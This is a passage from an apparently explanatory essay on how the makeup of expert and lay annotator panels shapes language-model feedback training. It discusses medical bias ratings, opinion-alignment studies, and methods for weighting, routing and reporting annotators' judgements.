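| Fields | Family, general, internal and emergency medicine | Social work, epidemiology, podiatry and others | Not applicable |
| Age and ethnicity | Unavailable | Unavailable | Sampled to match the US population |

Five of the nine equity experts also had medical training, so the two expert groups overlapped. Pfohl and colleagues say their recruitment method left them without further details of the experts' identities or training, so readers can't tell how many came from each country, what languages they spoke with patients or whether any had grown up poor. The consumers reported their age, gender and ethnicity, but a sample that matches the population on age and ethnicity could still contain too many graduates.

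The number of members can also make a panel look broader than it is. The median physician in this study rated 344 items, but one rated 3,006. Developers should therefore report both the number of members on a panel and how many judgements each kind of member supplied.

Commercial developers often disclose less. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, note that OpenAI has not made public the crowdworkers or data behind its production systems. Mercor said that 80% of its contractors in 2025 were in the United States, but that figure covers every occupation and doesn't show who judged which model.

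### Three groups judge the same medical answers

Pfohl and colleagues asked all three groups whether Med-PaLM 2's answers showed bias related to any aspect of identity, such as race, income or language. Some of the questions put to the model were ordinary health queries, and others were meant to provoke biased answers. At least three people from each group were supposed to rate each answer, and the table covers the 238 answers that all three groups rated.

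| Group | Individual ratings that reported bias | Answers that a majority called biased |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 8% | 1.7% |
| Health-equity experts | 22% | 8.0% |
| Consumers | 43% | 21.0% |

If a developer released every answer that a majority considered free of bias, the physicians would hold back 4 answers and the consumers 50.

Consumers aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for those aged 65 or over, the same rate as the equity experts. But age probably doesn't explain why physicians reported so little bias. Physicians 6 to 20 years past residency are mostly in their late thirties to early fifties, and consumers aged 35 to 54 reported bias in 40% of their ratings, far more often than the physicians did.

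Medical training may not account for the whole gap either. Each consumer rated three answers and typically took 13 minutes for all three. The physicians rated hundreds, typically spending about a minute on each answer, so they may have missed more or become used to certain phrases. All the consumers also lived in the United States.

The groups differed much more clearly in how often they reported bias than in where they found it. Krippendorff's alpha was close to the chance level of 0 in every group, at 0.09 for physicians, 0.12 for equity experts and 0.02 for consumers. Of the consumers' ratings, 57% were no bias, 23% minor bias and 20% significant bias. If three people rated answers at random in these proportions, at least two would agree on minor bias 14% of the time and on significant bias 10% of the time. About 24% of answers would therefore get a majority for bias if three-way splits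 counted as no bias, close to the 21% observed. The consumers' votes show that they see bias more readily than physicians do, but the votes are a poor guide to which 50 answers the developer should rewrite.

The difference between the two expert groups also depended on the questions. On seven sets of questions designed to expose bias, physicians reported it in 14.1% of answers and equity experts in 12.6%. Although these rates were similar, the two groups differed in what they objected to. For questions about health disparities in the United States, for example, equity experts more often reported that an answer was inaccurate for some groups or left out their experiences.

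Pairwise comparisons reduced the difference less than one might expect. The two groups compared Med-PaLM 2's answers to 1,061 common health questions with its predecessor's and chose the less biased answer to each.

| Group | Newer model less biased | Older model less biased | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 2.9% | 1.1% | 96.0% |
| Health-equity experts | 19.3% | 2.0% | 78.7% |

Both groups favoured the newer model when they had a preference, but the physicians had a preference in only about 42 pairs, compared with about 226 for the equity experts. A reward model trained on the physicians' choices would have very little data from which to learn about bias.

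### Community members as experts

Community members who serve as experts can have knowledge from lived experience that a degree does not provide. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018) describes a Chicago project to build a program that detects aggression and loss in tweets by young people involved with gangs. Two groups labelled the tweets. The domain experts were Black and Latino men and women who lived in the neighbourhoods the tweets came from and were affiliated with local violence prevention programmes. The others were social work students who had completed five stages of training. Two people from each group labelled every tweet, and an additional annotation broke ties when the students disagreed. Domain experts then reviewed the final labels.

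Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) compared the two groups' labels in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*. According to the abstract (listed by the conference as *Annotating Social Media Data From Vulnerable Populations*), the annotators labelled 1,851 tweets with images. The researchers concluded that disagreements between annotators are worth studying and that labelling such tweets requires domain expertise.

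The community members have an advantage here partly because they know relevant facts that others don't. For example, a student may read a line as a threat when a neighbour recognises it as a lyric by a local rapper who has just died. Anyone could look up the lyric, but only someone who suspected the line was a lyric would think to do so. The neighbour's knowledge is factual, like that of the pharmacist who knows that a double dose is dangerous.

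These experts didn't represent everyone in their neighbourhoods, though. People who work to prevent violence may be quicker to see a warning in a tweet than the person who wrote it. Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, came closer to the people who wrote the tweets by treating young people formerly involved with gangs as domain experts. But slang changes quickly, and because these young people were no longer involved with gangs, their knowledge of it may have been out of date.

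The choice of annotators can also affect which program appears to work best. Researchers often test programs against a "gold standard", a set of human judgements treated as correct. In *Turkers, Scholars, "Arafat" and "Peace"* (2015), Sen, Giesel and colleagues questioned whether one gold standard could serve everybody. They examined judgements of semantic relatedness, or how closely two terms, such as "Arafat" and "peace", are connected in meaning.

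Sen and colleagues collected 7,921 judgements from 72 scholars and 39 crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk. The crowdworkers' judgements differed significantly from those of other communities. Programs that matched crowdworkers' gold standards well did significantly worse against those from other communities. If a developer replaced the crowdworkers with scholars, a program that learned to satisfy the scholars might suit other people less well. Crowdworkers aren't a neutral sample of the public, so their disagreement with scholars doesn't show how far scholars differ from everyone else.

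### Disagreements about facts and about what matters

Suppose a new meal plan would lower the night worker's average blood sugar but raise her yearly risk of a dangerous low from 1% to 2%. Her physician thinks the long-term benefit to her kidneys is worth the added risk. She disagrees because she drives a forklift and is alone with her daughter all morning. They may disagree even if they believe the same numbers, and then more medical information won't change her mind. Correcting her estimate might change it if she thought the risk was 20%.

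The kinds of bias Pfohl and colleagues asked about cover both sorts of disagreement. One of their examples is an answer that falsely says young people are not at risk of joint conditions. Another correctly says that members of some group tend to be diagnosed with cancer later, but doesn't mention that they have less access to testing. A physician and an equity expert could agree on every fact in the second answer and disagree about whether the omission makes it biased.

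The researchers suggest that physicians may start from biological explanations of illness, equity experts from social ones, and consumers from their own lives. They didn't test this. Consumers may also have reported bias out of caution when they lacked the knowledge to judge. If so, part of the gap between consumers and physicians would come from differences in knowledge rather than values.

One of their exercises could help separate the two. Annotators saw two questions that differed only in details about the person asking, such as race or where they lived. They first decided whether the ideal answers should differ, then whether the actual answers did, and finally whether the pair showed bias. Physicians reported bias in 12.7% of the human-written pairs, and equity experts in 18.3%. Across those pairs and a second, model-generated set, equity experts were also more likely to say that the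 ideal answers should differ. The two groups can therefore disagree about bias in the same pair of answers because they started with different views of what each person needed to hear.

A developer could separate the causes more directly by telling physicians and patients the best estimate of the risk and then asking which meal plan they prefer, much as researchers could point out clichés to general readers. If the two groups still chose differently, they probably weigh the risk differently, although some patients might not have believed the estimate.

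### When a representative panel is wrong

People who want to rely on experts can reply that a panel isn't right just because it resembles the audience or the profession. For example, Pfohl and colleagues gave Med-PaLM 2 nine questions from earlier research on false beliefs about race in medicine, and five physicians and five equity experts rated each answer. One answer repeated the misconception that Black and White patients have skin of different thickness, but only one physician and one equity expert reported it as biased.

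Most of the raters also accepted answers that recommended outdated formulas for estimating kidney function. These formulas multiply the result for Black patients by a race coefficient, which makes their kidneys appear healthier than the same blood test would suggest for anyone else. If the night worker is Black, such a formula could delay her diagnosis of stage 3 kidney disease. Many of the physicians had probably learned these formulas as students, and a panel representative of their profession would include many others who had.

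A larger panel can make this worse, as it did with the rubric weights, because it represents the profession more accurately, including any mistake most of its members make. Suppose 20% of a profession would notice the error about skin. A majority of three randomly chosen members would catch it about 10% of the time, a majority of five about 6% of the time, and a majority of 25 less than 0.1% of the time.

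The majority on a panel that resembles the audience can also outvote the people an answer affects most. Suppose one in ten people who ask about night-shift meals has kidney disease, and the model suggests a high-protein snack that would be bad for them. A representative panel of ten would include one person with kidney disease. If she objects but the other nine like the snack, the answer passes.

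Letting any single objection block an answer would protect a person with kidney disease from a recommended snack that would harm her, but it would also block most answers. If three consumers judged each answer independently and each reported bias 43% of the time, at least one would object to about 81% of answers. The developer therefore has to know why someone objected. A dietitian can check her claim that the snack would harm her, and the approval of nine people who liked the taste doesn't address it. *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations* (Fleisig, 2026) similarly treats disagreement among users as information that can improve training, whereas a majority vote discards it.

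### Whose opinions models reflected after feedback training

If a panel's outlook carries over into training, it should be visible in the trained model. Santurkar and colleagues looked for such an outlook in nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, now mostly of historical interest. They gave each model 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans and compared the probabilities it assigned to the answers with how 60 demographic groups had responded.

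Their measure of alignment accounts for the order of the answers. Suppose a question has four answers from "a great deal" to "not at all", and half of a group chooses the first and half the second. If the model always chooses the first, half of its probability has to move by one step to match the group. The largest possible movement is three steps, so alignment is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. The table compares davinci, which had no feedback training, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

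| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The feedback-trained model was less like all four groups, but the drop was smaller for liberals and people with high incomes, so it ended up closer to them than to conservatives and people with low incomes. It was further from every group partly because it usually gave more than 99% of its probability to one answer, while people within each group disagree.

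Santurkar and colleagues note that OpenAI's feedback-trained models best matched the opinions of groups resembling the InstructGPT annotators, who were mostly young and had degrees. Hardly any of the annotators were 65 or over, an age group that every model in the study represented poorly. But the researchers say they can't conclude that the models absorbed the annotators' opinions, because OpenAI's production data isn't public. Feedback training also didn't shift every model toward these groups, since AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like models without such training.

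Later results are mixed. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven publicly available reward models on 493 of the survey questions and found that they aligned best with people from the American South with less formal education. This may partly reflect the method, which turns the rewards for each answer into probabilities, so a reward model that scores all the answers about equally will look most like whichever group is most divided. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 aligned slightly more with Democrats (0.709) than with Republicans (0.662).

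A controlled test avoids the problem of secret data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built their own training sets from survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differed. The pairs of groups differed by political party, education or religion. The researchers varied the first group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, then trained three models on each mixture. They scored a model by counting the questions on which it matched either group and taking the first group's share:

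agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

If group 1 supplies 70% of the training answers and the model gives group 1's answer on 90 of 100 such questions, agreement is 0.90 and training has amplified the imbalance by 20 points. On reworded training questions, every model and method amplified the imbalance to some extent. Amplification mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, although their answers still followed the larger group's. On new questions, the models' answers shifted in the same direction but by less.

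The experiment also suggests that a panel's influence can be hard to reverse. Liu and colleagues gave one model a strong preference for a party's opinions and then trained it further. Demonstrations split evenly between the parties made it roughly neutral again. But with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, an even split barely changed the model's preference, and only a clear majority of opposing opinions restored the balance. So if a developer trains a model on experts' answers first, adding an equal number of comparisons from patients may not be enough to offset the experts' influence. Smaller models trained on the first model's outputs also picked up its preferences, even when those outputs contained no questions about opinions.

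A developer might try to fill the gaps in a panel by asking a model to answer as the missing people would. Santurkar and colleagues tried this and found that most models' answers moved closer to those of the group they were imitating, but the models still represented some groups better than others. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) found that models with this kind of further training exaggerated the differences between groups about twofold, while models without it shrank them to about 70% of their real size. A simulated night worker might therefore object to technical language much more strongly than a real one would.

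None of these studies isolates the effect of expertise. OpenAI's annotators were crowdworkers who differed from the public in age, education and country all at once. Liu and colleagues controlled whose opinions the models learned, but they used survey answers from ordinary Americans, and having a degree doesn't mean knowing about the subject of a question. To isolate expertise, a developer could collect feedback on the night worker's questions from dietitians and from accountants of similar age, income, education and nationality, and train a copy of the same model on each group's feedback. Any differences between the two models too large to be chance would probably come from what dietitians learn, or from the kind of person who decides to become one.

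## Ways to combine expert and lay feedback

A developer with feedback from both dietitians and night workers usually wants to release one model, so she has to combine their judgements or choose between them. The right method depends on why the groups disagree. They may have answered different questions, made random errors, or wanted different things, and a method that works for one of these causes can work badly for another.

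### Dividing the question

The developer can ask each group only what it is best placed to judge. Experts judge whether an answer is correct and safe, users judge whether it is clear and useful, and a rule the developer wrote in advance combines the two sets of scores to choose between answers. This covers two of the three targets, correctness and user preference, separately. The third, the reader's interests, depends on both groups' judgments, because advice helps a reader only if it is right and she follows it.

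Suppose dietitians score three answers to the night worker's question for safety, and night workers score them for usefulness, both out of 10. The third answer is a cheerful list of snacks that omits the warning about skipping meals.

| Answer | Safety | Usefulness | Total if safety counts for 80% | Total if both count equally | Total if usefulness counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 9 | 4 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
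| Plain | 7 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Snack list | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 8.0 |

Each rule produces a different winner, even though nobody disputes the scores. A minimum safety score has the same problem. If night workers choose freely among the answers that meet it, they get the technical answer with a minimum of 8, the plain one with 6 and the snack list with 3. A dietitian can estimate how many extra dangerous lows the snack list would cause, but she can't determine from her training how many would be acceptable in exchange for an answer that more people finish reading. The choice of rule is therefore a value judgement, and whoever writes the rule may influence the model more than any rater does.

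Pan and colleagues recommend recording which verdicts follow from the stated criteria and which need an added assumption about trade-offs. But automated graders don't always obey a stated rule. The researchers gave reasoning models an explicit rule for handling conflicts from MultiPref on which four human raters agreed. GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 presentations, and an open-weight model did so in 25 of 29.

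Another problem with this division is that safety often depends on clarity. A reader who stops at the fourth paragraph of an answer will miss a warning in the ninth. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people often failed to identify the right condition even when the chatbot had named it. The developer could ask night workers to read each answer and write down what they would do next, then have the dietitians judge those plans instead of the text.

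### Weighting the two averages

When experts and lay raters estimate the same quantity, such as the average score night workers would give a meal plan, the developer can combine their ratings in a weighted average. The combined estimate is wE + (1 − w)L, where E is the experts' average rating, L is the lay raters' average, and w is the experts' weight, between 0 and 1.

Suppose the experts have a bias of b and their average has a variance of v_E, while the lay raters are unbiased and their average has a variance of v_L. By the earlier error formula, the experts' expected squared error is b² + v_E. If the two panels' random errors are independent, the combination has an error of

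error = w²(b² + v_E) + (1 − w)²v_L

Raising w increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which means that w(b² + v_E) = (1 − w)v_L. Solving for w gives

w = v_L / (v_L + v_E + b²)

The five experts from the earlier example have a v_E of 0.2 and a b of 0.8. Ten lay raters with a variance of 9 each have a v_L of 0.9. The best weight is therefore 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.64), or about 0.52, and the error is about 0.43. The table compares this with other choices.

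| How the developer combines the panels | Experts' weight | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Lay raters alone | 0 | 0.90 |
| Assumes the experts' bias is 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Counts all fifteen ratings equally | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Uses the true bias of 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Assumes the experts have no bias | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Experts alone | 1 | 0.84 |

Combining the two panels works better than using either alone, even if the developer assumes the bias is twice its true size or ignores it. The experts become less useful as she adds lay raters. With a hundred lay raters, the best weight for the experts falls to about 0.10 and the error falls to 0.08.

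To estimate b, she needs ratings of the same plans from a sample of the audience. One plan is not enough, because random error alone gives the difference between the two averages a standard deviation of about 1.05, which is larger than the bias of 0.8 she is looking for. If errors on different plans are independent, the average difference over 50 plans has a standard error of about 0.15, which is small enough to detect that bias. The sample also has to resemble the audience in its judgements. If she uses crowdworkers who overrate detailed plans as much as the dietitians do, the average difference will be close to zero and she will conclude that the dietitians are unbiased.

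If the bias is the same for every plan and she subtracts it, the best combination has an error of about 0.16, plus a little for the uncertainty in b. Weighting is more useful when the bias varies unpredictably from plan to plan. She can estimate the average squared bias by squaring the difference between the panels on each plan, averaging the squares, and subtracting 1.1, the part that comes from random error.

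The formula also fails if the lay raters are biased. If their average is 0.5 too high, the combination with a weight of 0.52 has an error of 0.69, because both panels err in the same direction. If their average is 0.5 too low, the biases partly cancel and the error is only 0.29. Weighting makes little sense for the question of whether to take two tablets, because an average of "no" and "yes" is not a useful answer.

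### Choosing the most reliable judge

A developer can estimate how reliable each person is on each kind of question, instead of giving a whole panel one weight. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let the reliability parameter β vary with both the person and the comparison. A dietitian might have a high β for questions about rice, on which she rarely errs, and a low β for questions about tablets.

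They tested the idea with four simulated teachers, each most reliable in a different area. The learners were control programs rather than language models. In simulation, one had to balance a pole on a cart and the other had to make a figure walk. A teacher compared two short clips of the program's behaviour, and the choices were used to train a reward model. The teacher for each comparison was either chosen at random or the one with the highest β for that comparison. The table gives the average final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation.

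| Teacher | Clips to compare | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Reward models disagree most | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most reliable | Reward models disagree most | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most reliable | Most similar | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most reliable | Balance of both | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Asking the most reliable teacher greatly improved walking, but the improvement in balancing could be chance, given the large spread over five runs. The researchers varied the clips because some comparisons fall between specialities, so no teacher judges them well. Similar clips avoid this, but the program may learn less from them, which may be why they did worse than the other selection methods at balancing.

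In these experiments, the program was given every teacher's β. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that no developer will have this information about real people, and suggest estimating it from how much a person's answers vary on similar questions. The simulation also gave all the teachers the same true reward, so they could disagree only by making mistakes. Members of a real panel may disagree because they want different things.

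A developer who estimates reliability from agreement can mistake a minority view for error. Suppose a panel has eight dietitians and two night workers. In each pair of answers, a dietitian has an 80% chance of choosing the technical answer, and a night worker has an 80% chance of choosing the plain one. Two dietitians agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a dietitian and a night worker agree only 32% of the time. The average agreement with the other nine members is 60% for a dietitian and 36% for a night worker. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would agree with each member 50% of the time, so the developer would rate that person as more reliable than the night workers, even though the night workers are as consistent as the dietitians.

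She could avoid this by testing people on questions with known answers, or by estimating each group's reward separately before comparing its members. The first works for tablets but not for matters of taste, and the second requires more than two night workers.

### Routing comparisons to experts

Routing reserves experts for the comparisons that seem to need them. A developer might show each pair of answers about nutrition to two lay raters, accept their verdict if they agree, and pay a dietitian only if they don't. This saves money, but it assumes that lay raters disagree on the comparisons they are likely to get wrong.

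Researchers can test that assumption with MultiPref, because two crowdworkers and two screened domain experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons. Some of the disputes Zhang and colleagues classified were therefore between experts, or between experts and crowdworkers. Miranda and colleagues introduced the dataset in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), which studies a different kind of routing, between human and AI feedback.

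*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared MultiPref's expert and crowdworker judgments. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, so each group's majority verdict often depends on the tie-breaking rule. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, including ties, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 comparisons. A developer who consulted experts only when lay raters disagreed would not have sent them these 265 comparisons, although both experts would have reversed the verdict.

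Sending experts the comparisons between closely matched models wouldn't have singled out the disputes either. Jha divided the comparisons into thirds by the difference in quality between the two models. The groups' majorities differed in 48% of comparisons in the closest third, 50% in the middle third and 51% in the widest third. The overall rate of disagreement depends on how ties are broken, but the lack of a trend suggests that the disputes were not mainly about models of nearly equal quality.

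Expertise doesn't explain all of these reversals. If four people split two against two for reasons unrelated to their training, the two experts would be on the same side a third of the time, because there are three ways to divide four people into pairs. Jha doesn't compare the reversals with that baseline. In MT-Bench, a second dataset, the benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous. Both groups were specialists, so the similar rate is a reason not to attribute MultiPref's 9.2% to expertise alone.

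Experts and lay annotators ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order, because many of the differences between their judgments cancelled out. Jha estimates that switching from one group to the other would change the order at least once in 28% of resampled six-model rankings and in 86% of ten-model rankings. Jha conjectures that a reward model may not benefit from the same cancellation, because it learns from individual comparisons, but didn't train one to test this.

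Replacing some annotators with an AI could also favour one group's preferences. Jha had three open-weight models judge pairs of answers from MultiPref. When a model gave the same verdict regardless of the order of the answers, it agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. In Jha's planned main analysis, the differences were 2.2 to 4.3 points, and two of the three could be due to chance. If the tendency is real, using such a model for part of the annotation would move the training data slightly towards what crowdworkers prefer.

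A developer can also use disagreement to estimate how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by a rough sign of strength, such as a quick response or high agreement between annotators, and trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to stronger preferences. It compares these signs only among similar cases, such as one person's response times, because a slow reader may have strong opinions. In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched ordinary training using only 61% to 83% of the data. Agreement across a mixed panel would be a poor sign of strength, though. If all the dietitians strongly prefer one answer and all the night workers strongly prefer the other, the low agreement will make both groups seem indifferent.

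### Keeping the groups separate

Recording only one verdict per comparison hides the minority's judgement from anyone who uses the data later. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) keep every annotator's ratings and let the developer decide later whose to follow. They train a model to predict each annotator's rating of a new item from the item's text and the annotator's recorded characteristics and other ratings. The developer then specifies a jury, such as four dietitians and eight night workers. The program draws matching annotators from the dataset and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median of these averages.

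Suppose the model predicts that every dietitian would give the technical answer 8 out of 10 and every night worker would give it 5. The developer accepts answers that average more than 6. A jury of six dietitians and six night workers gives 6.5, so the answer passes. Replacing two of the dietitians with night workers lowers the average to exactly 6, so the answer fails. Gordon and colleagues' program can search for the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict, so the developer can see how much the verdict depends on how she allocated the seats.

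They tested the method on 107,620 social media comments. Five annotators from a pool of 17,280 had rated the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 4. The table shows how far the predictions were from the actual ratings, on average.

| Whose ratings the model predicted | Ordinary model | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators, individually | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian annotators | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black annotators | 1.12 | 0.65 |
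| Average of ten annotators | 0.41 | 0.27 |

A version given people's group memberships but not their identities had an average error of 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning about individuals. This is a reason for developers to keep each person's ratings even if they only plan to compare professions.

Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries of twelve, and analysed 16 of these juries. Compared with the original data, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. They changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that a jury's composition affects the classifications, but not that the new ones were better, since people can reasonably disagree about which comments are toxic. The moderators were all between 18 and 34, and older moderators might have chosen different juries.

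The jurors' judgments are also only predictions. When the model has little data about a group, it relies on data from people who seem similar, sometimes so heavily that its predictions may miss what makes the group different. The test data included only 54 Hispanic conservative men, and a panel of five dietitians would provide far less data. Drawing many juries protects against a few bad predictions, but not against an error that affects most of the jurors.

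A simpler method is reweighting, in which the developer finds out what share of the audience belongs to each group and gives more weight to judgements from under-represented groups. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, do this by copying those groups' labels until the shares match. They simulated annotators of offensive language and hate speech, and found that an unrepresentative pool did little harm to accuracy but made the model's probabilities less trustworthy, which copying the labels corrected. An unrepresentative pool can favour the same option as the audience but exaggerate the margin, and training can amplify that margin further.

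In the earlier example, graduates chose the technical answer 70% of the time and non-graduates 30%, and a quarter of the audience had degrees. A panel of 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates would choose the technical answer 62% of the time. If the developer counts each non-graduate's label twelve times, she has 240 non-graduate labels and 80 graduate labels, and the technical answer's share falls to 40%, the same as in the audience.

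The copies contain no new information. Statisticians estimate how many equally weighted people a weighted sample is worth by dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights:

(80 × 1 + 20 × 12)² / (80 × 1² + 20 × 12²) ≈ 35

Weighting the 20 non-graduates on a panel of 100 annotators to count for three-quarters of the result makes the panel only about as precise as 35 equally weighted annotators. If non-graduates who take annotation work are more comfortable with technical language than other non-graduates, the weighting will magnify that difference too. It also can't represent a group that has no members on the panel.

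### Asking the public about the rules

A developer can also consult people about the rules a model should follow. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) divides this kind of work into learning what people value, reconciling their values into one target, and training a model to meet it. In the second step, the developer has to decide what to do when the public and her own experts disagree.

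OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which defines how the company wants its models to behave (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an attempt to compare those rules with public opinion. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their native language.

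The participants, who did not read the Model Spec, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt, explained their rankings, scored existing rubric items and wrote their own. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, chance would give 50%. OpenAI warns that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training and not from the rules.

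Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model used them to draft changes to the Model Spec, which went through OpenAI's internal review. According to a summary in LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for "an unspecified or broad audience". It did not allow political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support, because of the risk of large-scale targeting. Participants also supported erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that change pending further research.

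There is a good argument for overruling the participants on political targeting. Someone who ranks one persuasive letter sees only that letter, while the developer has to consider what a million of them would do. But a developer could use the same argument to dismiss almost any result she disliked. It would be harder to abuse if she stated in advance which risks would justify overruling the public and what evidence she would need. OpenAI did say that changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed. It also acknowledges that it never asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

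This exercise didn't compare the public with a panel of domain experts, so it can't show how biased such a panel would be. However, OpenAI released the participants' responses, so the data for other comparisons is more accessible than usual. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later published a dataset that pairs contested prompts with rubrics drawn from a crowd. Scores based on these rubrics predicted held-out rankings. Outsiders can therefore examine both a crowd's preferences and the criteria behind them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

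### What outsiders need to know about a panel

Few developers release enough information about an expert panel for anyone else to estimate its bias, which takes more than a job title and an agreement rate. More useful disclosures would let outsiders repeat the developer's calculations or try their own.

| What the developer discloses | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| How she recruited, tested and removed members | Whether the selection favoured people with her own views |
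| Their fields, training, countries and relevant experience | Which errors they may share, and whose knowledge is missing |
| How many judgements each person supplied | Whether a few members dominate |
| The exact instructions and the target | Whether the panel answered the question that matters |
| Each person's separate judgements, including repeated ones | How much members differ from one another and from themselves |
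| Ratings of the same answers by a sample of the audience | How large the bias is, and which kinds of answer it affects |
| The rule for combining judgements, and the results under other rules | Which verdicts depend on the developer's own values |

The audience's ratings are the most valuable item when the target is preference. If it is correctness, outsiders need independently checked answers instead.

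Jha recommends that anyone reporting how often an automated judge agrees with people say which people, and that datasets keep each annotator's labels. Two widely used datasets lack the information needed to tell whether two groups would have judged the same answers differently. HelpSteer2 provides combined scores without identifying the annotators, and in PRISM only one person rated each conversation.

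Publishing all this could reveal who is on the panel. On a panel of nine, for example, a reader might easily identify the only podiatrist from a small country. The developer could instead publish broad categories and random ID numbers, and let an independent auditor inspect the full records in confidence. She could still publish the bias, the variances and the combining rule, since these describe the group as a whole.

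A useful disclosure for the night worker's meal plans could fit in a short paragraph. It might say that five dietitians from two British hospitals scored 200 plans, and that ten night workers with type 2 diabetes scored 50 of them. It could add that the dietitians rated detailed plans 0.8 higher than the night workers did and brief plans 0.8 lower, and that the developer gave the dietitians' average a weight of 0.52. A reader who thought that weight too high could recalculate the scores of the 50 plans both groups scored, using a lower weight, and see which plans changed rank.
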